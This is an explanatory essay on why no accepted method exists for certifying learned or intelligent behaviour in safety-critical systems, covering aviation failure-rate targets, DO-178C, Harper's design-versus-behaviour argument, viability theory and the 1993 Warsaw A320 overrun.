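# Certifying Intelligent Behaviour in Safety-Critical Systems: Why No Accepted Method Exists and What One Would Need

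## How safety-critical systems are certified and what intelligent behaviour means

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, wreck equipment or harm the environment. Examples include flight controls, railway signalling, car brakes and infusion pumps. Before such a system goes into service, someone other than its maker usually has to certify it, which means formally finding that it is safe enough. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, describe certification as a third party's written assurance that something meets the requirements set for it. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, describe the judgement as more legal than scientific, because the assessor checks a system against rules an authority has set.

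The usual methods rely on engineers being able to write down what a system must do and then check that it does it. Two functions on the same passenger aeroplane show where this works and where it becomes difficult. The first, an altitude limiter, compares the altitude requested by the crew or the autopilot with a fixed ceiling and passes on the lower number. An engineer wrote it, and its core is a single line of code. The second function receives images from a forward-facing camera and reports the position of any other aircraft in them. Engineers made it by collecting labelled pictures and fitting a program to them, without writing down what an aircraft looks like from every angle, in every light and at every distance.

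Functions of this second sort are close to market. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, the aviation journalist Thierry Dubois listed traffic detection among the AI applications that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) might approve first.

### From hazard to approval

Engineers start work on an aeroplane system with a functional hazard assessment, before anybody chooses a computer. They list the system's functions, consider what would happen if each one stopped or misbehaved, and grade the consequence. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), contains the grades for large aeroplanes in the United States. Each grade has a permitted frequency and, through the industry standards, an integrity level, known in aviation as the development assurance level (DAL).

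| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
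| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement, and meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. A separate rule forbids, with narrow exceptions, designs in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

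The assessment shows that the limiter can be more dangerous when it malfunctions than when it stops working. If it stops working, the aeroplane may climb above its ceiling. If it malfunctions and passes on a value that is far too low, the aeroplane may descend into a hillside. If the analysts classify that outcome as catastrophic, the limiter is a level A item, even if it is only one line of code.

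Other industries use similar grades with different labels. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems in industry, has safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with 4 the strictest. ISO 26262, its adaptation for road vehicles, has levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest, the reverse of aviation's order. The ASIL also depends on how often the dangerous situation arises and whether a driver could control it. All these schemes assign a level to a function in its setting, never to a technology. For example, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, states that aviation's level D may be enough for a system that could cause loss of control of a small drone.

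Once the level is fixed, engineers work down through increasingly detailed requirements to the code, then back up through increasingly large tests, a process they draw as a V. For the limiter, the top requirement is that the aeroplane shall not fly above its ceiling. The next requirements cover the flight control system, followed by one for the software, for example that the output shall equal the ceiling whenever the requested altitude exceeds it. Engineers then settle the design (how many computers, which sensors, what happens when a sensor drops out) and write the code. On the way up, they test the software item, then the system, then the aeroplane.

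Traceability means keeping documented links between the stages of the V. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain how this works under DO-178C, the aviation software standard. Each requirement must be linked to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines and the test results. Following the links backwards can reveal code that no requirement called for. Structural coverage supports traceability by measuring how much of the program's structure the requirement-based tests have exercised. The applicant submits a plan and then the evidence, and the authority makes its finding.

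### Why software has a process and no failure rate

The table assigns probabilities to failure conditions but deliberately leaves out the probability that a programmer made a mistake. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, and an error as, among other things, a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures.

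The distinction makes sense because the two kinds of failure arise differently. A pump seal wears out, so engineers can measure its failure rate by running a thousand seals until they leak. A mistake in code is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure each time the triggering input occurs. A second identical computer protects against a broken chip but not against a mistake in the code, because both computers run the same code. The number of times the limiter's code "fails per hour" therefore depends on how often the triggering input occurs, and nobody knows which input that is, because a known mistake would have been corrected.

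One could try to test every case. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems, and notes that for complex or highly integrated ones it may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests. The second obstacle appears very early. If the limiter reads the requested altitude and the ceiling as two 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and at a million tests a second they would take about 585,000 years. Testers get by with a handful because they know the rule:

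output = min(requested altitude, ceiling)

The behaviour changes only where the two numbers are equal, so testers check values just below, at and just above that point, as well as the extremes. They can take this shortcut only if someone has written the rule.

Development assurance fills the gap. This is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors that matter. More severe consequences call for more rigour. DO-178C specifies objectives, activities for meeting them and evidence that the developer has met them, and the set of objectives depends on the software level. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) call this approach process-based certification in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* and observe that most current standards use it.

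This argument is indirect, because a disciplined process makes errors less likely but does not show how many remain. The main argument for relying on it is that it seems to have worked. The FAA credits aviation's safety record to disciplined systems engineering, clear responsibilities, thorough testing and the management of risk in service. That record comes overwhelmingly from software that people wrote line by line, and how far it applies to anything else is an open question.

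### Verification and validation

The terms "verification" and "validation" recur at every step of the chain and are easy to confuse. Verification checks that a design or product meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification describes what the real environment requires. In the FAA's account of development assurance, engineers validate that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them.

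If the limiter's specification sets a ceiling of 39,000 feet and tests confirm that no request above it gets through, verification succeeds. But if the ceiling should drop to 10,000 feet when the cabin loses pressure and nobody wrote that down, the limiter still passes every test. Only validation could have caught the omission, and it depends on people who understand flying well enough to notice what is missing.

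### What makes a method "accepted"

The law mostly states the results required. For example, Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules requires that catastrophic failure conditions be extremely improbable, and leaves the applicant to show that they are. Industry bodies write the methods for doing so. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the aircraft and its systems, including how to validate requirements and verify the implementation. DO-178C, from the US body RTCA, covers the software in those systems, and EUROCAE publishes the European equivalent as ED-12C.

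A standard becomes an accepted means of compliance when an authority announces that it will recognise work that follows it. The FAA did this for DO-178C in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Applicants do not have to use this method, but those who do must follow it in all applicable respects. The circular's European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), allows an alternative if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it for the product in question. In principle, then, an applicant without an accepted standard may still try, but must develop a method and persuade the authority to accept it at the same time.

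Regulators can also take time to accept a revised standard. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the FAA still formally recognises the older edition, ARP4754A, in its circular on aircraft development, while EASA issued guidance covering ARP4754B in December 2024.

Outside aviation, "accepted" has a looser meaning. Delseny and colleagues point out that car equipment has no certification of its own. Authorities approve the vehicle model, and manufacturers adopt ISO 26262 voluntarily. European railways use an independent assessor, and one permitted argument for a new system is that its differences from a similar existing system add no new risks and increase no existing ones.

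### Neural networks, weights and training

The camera function contains a neural network, which is a program built from many small arithmetic units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers, the weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The results become the inputs of the next layer. The first layer's inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. The last layer's output, in this example, is the position of an aircraft or the absence of one.

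Training is the procedure that sets the weights. In supervised learning, the kind discussed here, developers supply images labelled with the correct answers. A training program runs an image through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. Tambon and colleagues describe ordinary programming as deductive, because programmers write the rules down, and training as inductive, because it derives the rules from examples.

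Durand and colleagues divide the data into three independent sets. The training set fits the weights, and the validation set helps developers choose settings such as the number of layers. The test set, which the developers never see, shows whether the network generalises, meaning whether it performs well on inputs outside its training data. ("Validation" in this sense has nothing to do with validating requirements, an unlucky clash for anyone who works in both fields.)

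After training, developers can freeze the weights. A network of the kind Durand and colleagues consider is then deterministic, meaning that the same image always gives the same answer. Certifiers' concerns about it therefore don't come from randomness.

### What counts as intelligent behaviour

For certification purposes, intelligent behaviour is behaviour a system selects by learning, planning or inference in situations its designers did not list individually. "Selects" means only that a computation determines the output and that nobody worked out the right output for that case beforehand. The FAA insists on treating AI as an algorithm or computer, because describing it in human terms blurs who is responsible, and responsibility rests with the designer unless the law places it elsewhere.

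Taken too literally, the definition covers nearly everything. Even an autopilot holding altitude meets combinations of speed, weight and gust that no engineer listed. But an engineer wrote the formula that turns an altitude error into an elevator movement, and can use it to work out the aeroplane's response across the whole range without running the program. For a planner that finds a route around a storm, the engineer wrote the search procedure but not the routes. This difference seems the most useful place to draw the line, though some systems will be hard to classify.

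The terms "automatic", "autonomous", "adaptive" and "learned" are related to "intelligent" but have different meanings. An automatic system, such as a thermostat, carries out a task without a person operating it moment by moment. Fisher and colleagues define an autonomous system as one that makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision, and autonomy comes in degrees. An adaptive system changes its behaviour while in service. A learned component computes a function that developers fitted to data.

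The clearest example of autonomy without intelligence is the driverless metro. Driverless metros have run since the 1980s, and Delseny and colleagues note that they contain no machine learning and are certified from end to end. This was possible because the environment was controlled, with new trains on new infrastructure. The camera function is intelligent but not autonomous, since it only reports what is in view and a pilot or another system acts. Regulators' scales can hide this difference. The levels in EASA's draft guidance (2026), from assistance through cooperation to advanced automation, rank systems by the human's role, so a large neural network that only advises can sit at the bottom of the scale.

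Expert systems can behave intelligently without learning. They draw conclusions from facts and rules that specialists have written, and those conclusions can follow from combinations of rules that nobody examined together. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that EASA separates such systems from ordinary rule-based programs, in which every rule is hand-written into the code and fully traceable. An expert system with a small enough rule base would presumably count as an ordinary program, since engineers could list every outcome.

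The remaining distinction, between learned and adaptive systems, affects how a system can be assessed. The FAA calls AI "learned" if it is static once in service and "learning" if it keeps changing. Engineers can assess a frozen network as a finished design and reassess it with each update. A controller that keeps learning in flight may come to differ from the version they assessed, so the assurance has to cover the learning itself. The FAA regards this kind of assurance as a research topic.

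| System | Acts without a person's continuous control | Fitted to data | Changes in service | Intelligent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot holding altitude | Yes, under supervision | No | No | No |
| Driverless metro | Yes | No | No | No |
| Expert system advising a crew | No | No | No | Yes |
| Frozen network detecting aircraft | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Controller that keeps learning in flight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

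The camera function enters the certification chain where the limiter did. Engineers can list its failure conditions (a missed aircraft, a false report, a wrong position) and grade them. Durand and colleagues do this for a similar function in an illustrative hazard table, which rates a camera system's failure to detect the runway as major, level C, and an erroneous pitch angle elsewhere on the aircraft as catastrophic. Engineers can also write the top requirement, that the function shall detect other aircraft. At the next step, the limiter's engineer wrote a rule and then a line of code to match. The camera function instead has thousands or millions of weights, and no engineer can derive any one of them from the requirement above it. The FAA concludes that existing software guidance is not adequate for learned AI, much as a joint SAE and EUROCAE committee found in 2021.

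## Why checking a design against its specification does not establish that behaviour is safe

Suppose engineers could prove that the camera function's weights match a written specification. Chris Harper's *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* gives reasons to think they still would not know whether the function was safe. Harper, then a doctoral student at the University of the West of England, wrote the paper in October 2000 after a debate on the University of York's Safety Critical Systems mailing list. Ken Frith had started the debate by asking how anyone could vouch for a system that keeps learning and altering itself.

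### Harper's argument

The argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Software design methods preserve properties of descriptions, such as consistency between a specification and a program.
2. Intelligence is a property of behaviour, meaning what a system does in its environment.
3. Methods that deal only with descriptions cannot establish properties of behaviour.
4. Therefore these methods cannot certify that an intelligent system behaves safely.

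Harper had two families of methods in mind. Structured methods, such as the Yourdon method, give developers a fixed sequence of steps and diagrams that makes errors less likely. Formal methods replace the diagrams with mathematical logic. In the B method, for example, engineers write the specification as logical statements and refine it towards a program in stages, without introducing new errors. Harper valued this work, especially for software at SIL 3 and 4. But he complained that developers learn from it how to define a system and very little about which system to define.

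Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. In system design, some of these axioms state the required behaviour. A proof about the altitude limiter, whether a person writes it or a machine generates it in minutes, would miss the forgotten cabin-pressure case just as the tests did, because it would take the wrong ceiling as an axiom.

Harper drew on the mailing list for the premise about intelligence. Mike Ellims had written that embedded software creates a hazard only when it interacts with the outside world. Peter Ladkin had written that nobody could show that a system's "intelligence" introduces no safety risks, at least not by any method close to what formal-methods researchers mean by verification. The camera function shows why the environment matters, because the same frozen network might find every aircraft against a clear sky but miss some against snow-covered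 mountains.

### Design science and natural science

Harper divided the knowledge that goes into a system into two kinds. "Design science", which includes formal methods, is knowledge of how to express a problem and turn that expression into a working implementation. "Natural science", which requirements come from, is knowledge that explains and predicts what happens in the world, whatever technology the engineers use.

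Harper compared two parts of a 1994 paper by Nancy Leveson and colleagues about specifying TCAS II, the system that warns airliner crews of nearby traffic and tells them how to avoid it. One part uses a feedback model from control engineering to discuss collision avoidance itself, including which aspects of it the requirements should capture. The other presents a specification language based on diagrams of states and transitions. By his count, the first took about five pages and the second about twenty. He called this a crude measure, but thought it reflected the priorities of a research community that had spent two decades on the very hard problem of programming errors. When customers began asking for intelligent behaviour, that community had no theory from which to derive the requirements.

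Formal-methods researchers might object that a theory of behaviour could never be as certain as a proof. Harper agreed, citing the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory about the world stands only until a test contradicts it. But a proof that a program matches its specification holds as long as neither changes. Harper thought this difference did no harm. Airliners still fly on control laws based on Newton's mechanics, which physicists have known for a century to be incomplete. He asked the safety community to work out how many serious attempts at refutation a theory should survive before engineers rely on it.

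Engineers trust Newtonian mechanics because they know where it becomes inaccurate and by how much. At airliner speeds, the correction from relativity is smaller than one part in a trillion. To be trusted in the same way, a theory of intelligent behaviour would need similarly well-known limits, and a long run of passed tests does not provide them.

Harper repeated advice that several people on the list had worked out together, to be followed until such a theory existed. An engineer whose customer wants AI in a safety-critical product should first try to redesign the product without it. If the customer refuses, the engineer should isolate the AI or interlock it with conventional components, or withdraw from the project if no reasonable interlock exists. To justify withdrawing, Ladkin cited the British Computer Society's code of practice, which he read as requiring engineers to tell customers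 when they ask for something beyond the state of the art. A customer who could find no willing safety analyst would "either have to give up, or face jail".

This relies on the profession refusing together and on the law supporting that refusal. But Harper's co-author Alan Winfield (2017) wrote in *Part 1*, a blog post on autonomous systems and safety, that no country wanted to be left behind in the race to profit from these technologies, and that governments were under commercial and political pressure to be more permissive.

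### What a theory of behaviour supplies

Harper expected the theory to come from the mathematics of stability. Lyapunov stability concerns a system whose state x changes at a rate that depends on the state:

ẋ = f(x)

A resting point x* is a state where f(x*) = 0, so that the system stays put if nothing disturbs it. The resting point is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that

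‖x(0) − x*‖ < δ implies ‖x(t) − x*‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0

Engineers can keep the system as close to the resting point as they like by starting it close enough. They usually show this without solving the equation, by finding a Lyapunov function V(x), which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the resting point, positive at every other state nearby, and never increases as the system moves. If such a function exists, the resting point is stable.

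Cruise control gives a simple case. Let e be the difference between the car's actual speed and the set speed. The controller corrects the error in proportion to its size, while hills and wind add a disturbance w:

ė = −ke + w

The function V = ½e² changes at the rate −ke² + ew. With no disturbance, this rate is negative whenever there is an error, so the error decays to zero. If the disturbance stays within ±W, V still falls whenever the error is larger than W/k. With k = 0.5 per second and W = 1 m/s², the car settles to within 2 m/s of the set speed. The proof does not cover a hill steep enough to push the disturbance beyond W.

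Viability theory, which Harper traced to W. Ross Ashby's work in the 1950s, extends this approach to systems that must also avoid hazards. Let K be the set of acceptable states, and let the system have some choice of control at each moment. The viability kernel is the part of K from which the system can stay acceptable forever:

Viab(K) = {x₀ in K : some permitted control keeps x(t) in K for all t ≥ 0}

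A state can be in K but outside the kernel. For example, a car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has not crashed, but braking cannot prevent a crash.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state is its distance d and its speed v, and K contains every state in which the car has not hit the obstacle. A car that brakes at a constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Leaving out reaction time and steering, the kernel is therefore

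d ≥ v²/2a

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop. On ice, where it might manage only 2 m/s², it needs 225 m. If a stopped lorry is 100 m ahead and the car brakes as hard as it can, it stops with 25 m to spare when there is no ice, but on ice it hits the lorry at about 22 m/s. Full braking was the correct decision both times, and no other use of the brakes would have done better.

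Harper concluded that a system's environment can push it into an unsafe state even when the system chooses a reasonable action, as he believed had happened when an Airbus overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. He suggested measuring how often disturbances of each size occur to find how much risk would remain even with perfect decisions. Once the system's own failures added less than perhaps a tenth of that risk, he saw little point in reducing them further.

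The kernel also gives engineers a requirement they can write down. If the car can detect obstacles only up to 100 m ahead, its speed must not exceed √(2ad), which is about 35 m/s for a deceleration of 6 m/s² and 20 m/s for 2 m/s². A programmer can implement that rule and a formal method can verify the code, but engineers need measurements of tyres and roads to choose between 6 and 2 m/s².

In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) set a similar requirement for an automated emergency brake, EB(S) ⊆ S. If the brake activates when the car is in a state inside the safe set S, the car must remain inside S. The kernel is a natural candidate for S. They also pointed out that a car drives in an open context, an environment that nobody can describe fully enough to specify what the car should do in all conditions. In such an environment, finding S is the difficult part.

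### Where the argument goes too far

Control engineers have long modelled environments, and formal methods can be applied to their models. A hybrid-system model combines a program's modes with equations for the physical world. For the braking car, the modes might be "cruise" and "brake". In the equations, the distance d to the lorry shrinks at the speed v, and in brake mode v falls at the rate a. Engineers can then prove that a program which always switches to full braking before d falls to v²/2a never hits the lorry. This is a formal proof about behaviour in an environment, the kind of proof that Harper's third premise rules out.

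A weaker form of the premise still holds. A proof can cover the environment in the model, but somebody still has to find out whether the model matches the real road. Harper came close to saying this when he praised the feedback model in Leveson's paper and named control theory as the natural science behind most of the safety-critical systems he knew.

But in that form the point applies to all software. The altitude-hold autopilot also depends on a model of the world, and authorities certify autopilots. In a footnote, Harper asked what his view implied about the safety cases for existing automatic flight systems, since they met one definition of an intelligent system. A reasonable answer is that aerodynamics predicts very well what happens when an elevator moves. The argument therefore depends more on the factual claim that nobody has an equally good theory of intelligent behaviour than on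 the gap between descriptions and behaviour, which is always there.

That claim is much stronger for perception than for motion. In the braking example, physics applies once the car has the information that a lorry is 100 m ahead, but no comparable theory connects the brightness of pixels to the presence of a lorry. Robin Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) identify the same difficulty in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. They argue that every interactive system needs a model of its world to calculate what to do, and that assurance requires this model to be accurate. In an autonomous vehicle, a learned perception system builds the model, and on the traditional view of dependability, nobody can assure its accuracy.

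Adaptive flight control lies between these cases. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its control system, partly so that the pilot could still fly it normally if it lost some control surfaces. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) quotes a 2010 account of how engineers verify such a controller using Monte Carlo simulation, running it through many simulated cases with randomly drawn conditions. Random sampling cannot completely cover a continuous range of states, although the account calls the range "exhaustive". Still, the simulator contains a good theory of flight, so engineers can learn about a real aircraft from each run. A simulator for the camera function would have to produce convincing images of everything the camera might see, and its builders have no established theory for judging when they have succeeded.

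### The bet on behaviour-based robotics

Harper also predicted which kind of AI would become dependable. He rejected what he called classic AI, in which a robot senses its surroundings, builds a symbolic model of them, plans a sequence of actions and carries it out. Robots built this way in the 1960s and 1970s could stack blocks in plain rooms, but outdoors they froze or bumped into things. Their own shadows could fool them, especially early and late in the day, when shadows were long.

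Leveson had told the mailing list about a more recent incident at a demonstration of an automated highway. The car she was riding in suddenly turned left on a straight, closed stretch of road, and the safety driver had to grab the wheel. He explained that a shadow perhaps four inches wide had confused the vision system. Harper guessed that the car's model of the world had failed to keep up with the changing image, though he did not know how the system worked.

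Harper preferred behaviour-based robotics, which Rodney Brooks had pioneered in the 1980s. A behaviour-based robot has no central model of the world. Its designers build separate modules, each linking certain sensor readings directly to actions for one task, such as avoiding obstacles. When two modules produce conflicting actions, a fixed priority determines which one the robot takes. Jonathan Connell used a version of this design for a robot that wandered around an office collecting empty drink cans while people came and went. Harper thought the design suited safety work because each module was simple and ran independently of the others. Engineers might also be able to prove each module stable separately.

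Harper's own method used Lyapunov functions to design the modules, whereas engineers normally used them to analyse a finished controller. By late 2000 a controller designed this way had balanced a pole on a cart in simulation, and he was building the physical version. A German group had designed robot modules around stable target states, but Harper saw no way in their method to get from a customer's requirement to those states. He thought industrial use might be ten years away. He also recorded, with some disagreement, that researchers in the field had already dropped Connell's approach in favour of machine learning.

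Machine learning then advanced without the kind of theory Harper wanted. Ladkin, writing 24 years after the mailing-list debate, says that neural networks trained on large data sets have more or less taken over the field, and that people put them in road vehicles because of their abilities in vision. But he says that how to verify and validate them in safety-critical applications is still an open question. Harper therefore backed the wrong technology, but his account of the problem has held up better than his solution. The success of neural networks shows that engineers can build a system that works without understanding why it works. It does not refute Harper's claim, which was about dependable systems, because a system can work well most of the time without being dependable.

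### Rushby's minimum competency

Twelve years before Harper, the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a way to make progress without a theory of intelligence. His report for NASA, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988), considered advisory systems for airliner cockpits, mostly expert systems and planners. He wrote that such software generally had no requirements, so its users might not notice when it failed. A wrong diagnosis could look reasonable until somebody performed an autopsy or took the engine apart.

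Rushby proposed separating the parts of the job that engineers could specify from the part they could not. Service requirements cover matters such as input formats, speed and explanations, and engineers can treat them like those of any other program. Competency requirements cover the part that calls for knowledge or skill, and Rushby divided them into desired and minimum competency. The desired competency is how well the system should perform, often in comparison with people. For example, a panel of experts judged the recommendations of MYCIN, a medical expert system, correct in 65% of cases, while none of the human practitioners in the same blind test scored above 62.5%. The minimum competency is the worst performance allowed, and it can be precise even when the desired competency is vague.

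Rushby's example was a program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft, sometimes to be dropped by parachute. The best loading plan was hard to define or recognise, but everyone could agree that the aircraft must stay in balance while the crew moved and dropped the equipment. A separate program could calculate the centre of gravity at each stage. Once a minimum requirement was stated precisely, engineers could again use testing, reliability analysis and mathematical proof. Rushby thought that a system's acceptance might depend more on formal guarantees of how badly it could perform than on evidence of how well it usually performed.

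This avoids much of Harper's problem, because the safety limit comes from aerodynamics and nobody needs to understand how the planner works. It works when an existing theory can describe the harm and a simpler program can check for it. The camera function fails the second condition. Its minimum competency might be never to miss an aircraft within a certain range, but a program that checked its output would have to determine whether an aircraft was there, which is the camera function's own task.

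Rushby also wanted developers to write down an explicit model of the subject behind an expert system's rules, so that people could examine it. He compared the rules themselves to assembly language, which is used to instruct machines but is badly suited to human thought. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) then developed ways to specify expert systems formally. Ladkin now considers software based on symbolic techniques, such as expert systems, mostly amenable to standard verification and validation. But he says that IEC 61508 does not handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse, such as trained networks, and that statistical alternatives remain controversial for safety-related software.

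Rushby asked in 1988 how to use AI techniques without "the frailties of 'AI-like' behavior", and Rueß and Burton posed the same challenge in almost the same words in 2022. Rueß and Burton describe a "semantic gap" between the function people intend and the function they specify, which is the same as Harper's problem. The gap appears even in work on certification. Fisher and colleagues define a reliable system as one that consistently meets its requirements and so makes good decisions in all situations, but they treat what makes a decision good as outside their paper's scope.

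Rushby's position has become stricter. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which is considered infeasible for AI and machine learning. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) objects that attention has drifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argues that it should move in the opposite direction. For the loading planner, this would mean focusing on the centre-of-gravity check. For the camera function, engineers would first have to find something else on the aircraft that could do the same job.

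## The failure-rate target and its assumption of a human in command

The braking car and the loading planner each had a safety limit that engineers could write down. An authority must also decide how often a system may break such a limit. For catastrophic failure conditions on large aeroplanes, the permitted rate is about once in a billion flight hours, and the calculation behind that figure assumes a human pilot.

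### Where 10⁻⁹ comes from

British regulators worked out the first version of the failure-rate target for Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems. They reasoned that all the systems of a new design together should cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours.

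That target was hard to use. Nobody could tell whether an aeroplane met it until engineers had analysed every system on board and added up the results. The regulators therefore assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 1/10 due to systems = 10⁻⁷ per hour

10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each

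The same steps appear in AMJ 25.1309, guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (EASA's predecessor) that closely follows a 1988 FAA circular. AMJ 25.1309 describes the figure of a hundred as "assumed, arbitrarily". An aeroplane with 500 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have five systems accidents in ten million hours, half the historical rate from all causes.

The FAA has kept the numbers because aircraft designed with them, alongside fail-safe design, have had an acceptable safety record. It does not treat them as goals for the accident rate, and it does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

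### The other nine-tenths

The budget covers only the one accident in ten attributed to faults inside the aircraft's systems. If an accident arises from the way the aircraft deals with its surroundings, investigators attribute it to human error, weather or some other cause. The calculation therefore assumes that pilots handle every interaction with the environment and that the systems pass on their commands. Harper thought this assumption was reasonable for the hydraulic and mechanical controls of the time, but needed re-examining once computers began to generate commands themselves.

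The definitions in AMJ 25.1309 follow the same division. They cover failures, errors (incorrect actions by the flight crew or maintenance staff) and events (occurrences that originate outside the aeroplane, such as gusts). Suppose the camera function misses an aircraft against snow-covered mountains. No part has broken, no one on board has done anything wrong, and snow on mountains is normal. Under the FAA's broader 2024 definition, the missed aircraft could count as a development error, but such errors are not assigned a probability.

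Harper overstated his case a little. The same guidance tells analysts to examine how each function normally responds to unusual external conditions, so the hazard assessment covers the environment, even if the numerical budget does not.

The failure analysis includes pilots as the people who respond to failures. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If the crew can recognise a warning and the response does not overload them, analysts may assume that they carry it out. This in effect gives the pilot's part of the response a failure probability of zero. A design with no crew cannot use this assumption, so whatever takes over the response needs its own failure probability.

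### What happens to the sum when a machine decides

Suppose, for illustration, that crew misjudgement causes six in ten severe accidents, and that a machine exactly as skilled as the crew takes over their decisions.

| Cause of severe accidents | Rate per hour, crew in command | Rate per hour, machine in command |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Crew misjudgement | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
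| Weather and other causes | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

The aeroplane is as safe as before, but its systems now use seven times their budget. If the authority counts the machine's misjudgement as one catastrophic failure condition and holds it to 10⁻⁹, the machine must cause accidents 600 times less often than the crew it replaces. If the authority instead raises the systems budget to 7 × 10⁻⁷, it allows a manufacturer the accident rate it used to accept from pilots, and passengers may not agree to that.

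Either way, the division by a hundred stops making sense. Engineers can list the ways a pump or a display can fail, but a machine can misjudge any situation it meets, so somebody would have to group these situations before giving each group a share of the budget.

### The Warsaw overrun

Harper doubted that anyone could claim 10⁻⁹ for autonomous behaviour, because the failure rate cannot fall below the risk that remains even with perfect decisions. His example was the Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. In his account, the braking system was right to wait until the aircraft's weight rested evenly on its wheels, since uneven braking can send an aircraft off the side of the runway. He said the principal cause was that air traffic control had given the pilots the wrong wind information. Harper relied on internet material and his memory of news reports, and he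 invited corrections.

Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) supplies several. The tower told the crew of Lufthansa flight 2904 to expect a wind of 25 km/h from 160 degrees, which on that runway meant roughly equal crosswind and headwind. But a storm front was crossing the airport, and at touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The crew had also added speed after hearing reports of windshear, and they descended through 50 feet nearly 30 knots above the reference speed of 130.

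The pilot banked to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. The left wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Until then, the aircraft's logic blocked two of its means of stopping, the ground spoilers and reverse thrust. The spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, would deploy only if both main landing gear legs were compressed or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required both legs to be compressed. The crew could not override either condition. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after the left wheels touched, and the accident report is inconsistent about why. Water on the runway also weakened the braking. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

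The commission concluded that the crew's incorrect decisions and actions had caused the accident. The braking logic contributed, as did an operating manual that did not explain how much further the aircraft would roll after a fast approach. The tower's wind data were late, but the cockpit displays showed the tailwind, the pilots talked about the wind changing, and abandoning the landing was "justified and still feasible".

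Harper's defence of the braking logic is also weaker than it seems. During the roll the aircraft slowed at about 2.1 m/s² on average. At that rate it would have needed about 1,820 m to stop from its speed at first touch, and it had 2,030 m left. This estimate is optimistic, because the wings were still carrying much of the weight, so the tyres would have gripped less. Still, the commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override.

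Whether the environment defeated the system depends on where the system ends. The brake controller had no say in the speed, the bank or the decision to land, so from its position Harper's description is fair. A machine that had replaced the crew would have made the decision to land itself, and it would have had a safe alternative. The floor for such a machine is the sum, over all disturbances, of

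P(disturbance) × P(no available action avoids the accident, given the disturbance)

Harper's plan to measure how often disturbances of each size occur would give only the first factor. The FAA lets analysts assume that between 3 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 flights have a tailwind above 10 knots during take-off or landing. If severe accidents from all causes occur about once in a million hours, nearly all of those flights must end safely. The second factor can therefore be tiny, and it shrinks further if the machine starts avoiding trouble early. It surely has some minimum, since recovery is impossible from a violent enough gust close to the ground, but we can learn little from Warsaw about how high that minimum is.

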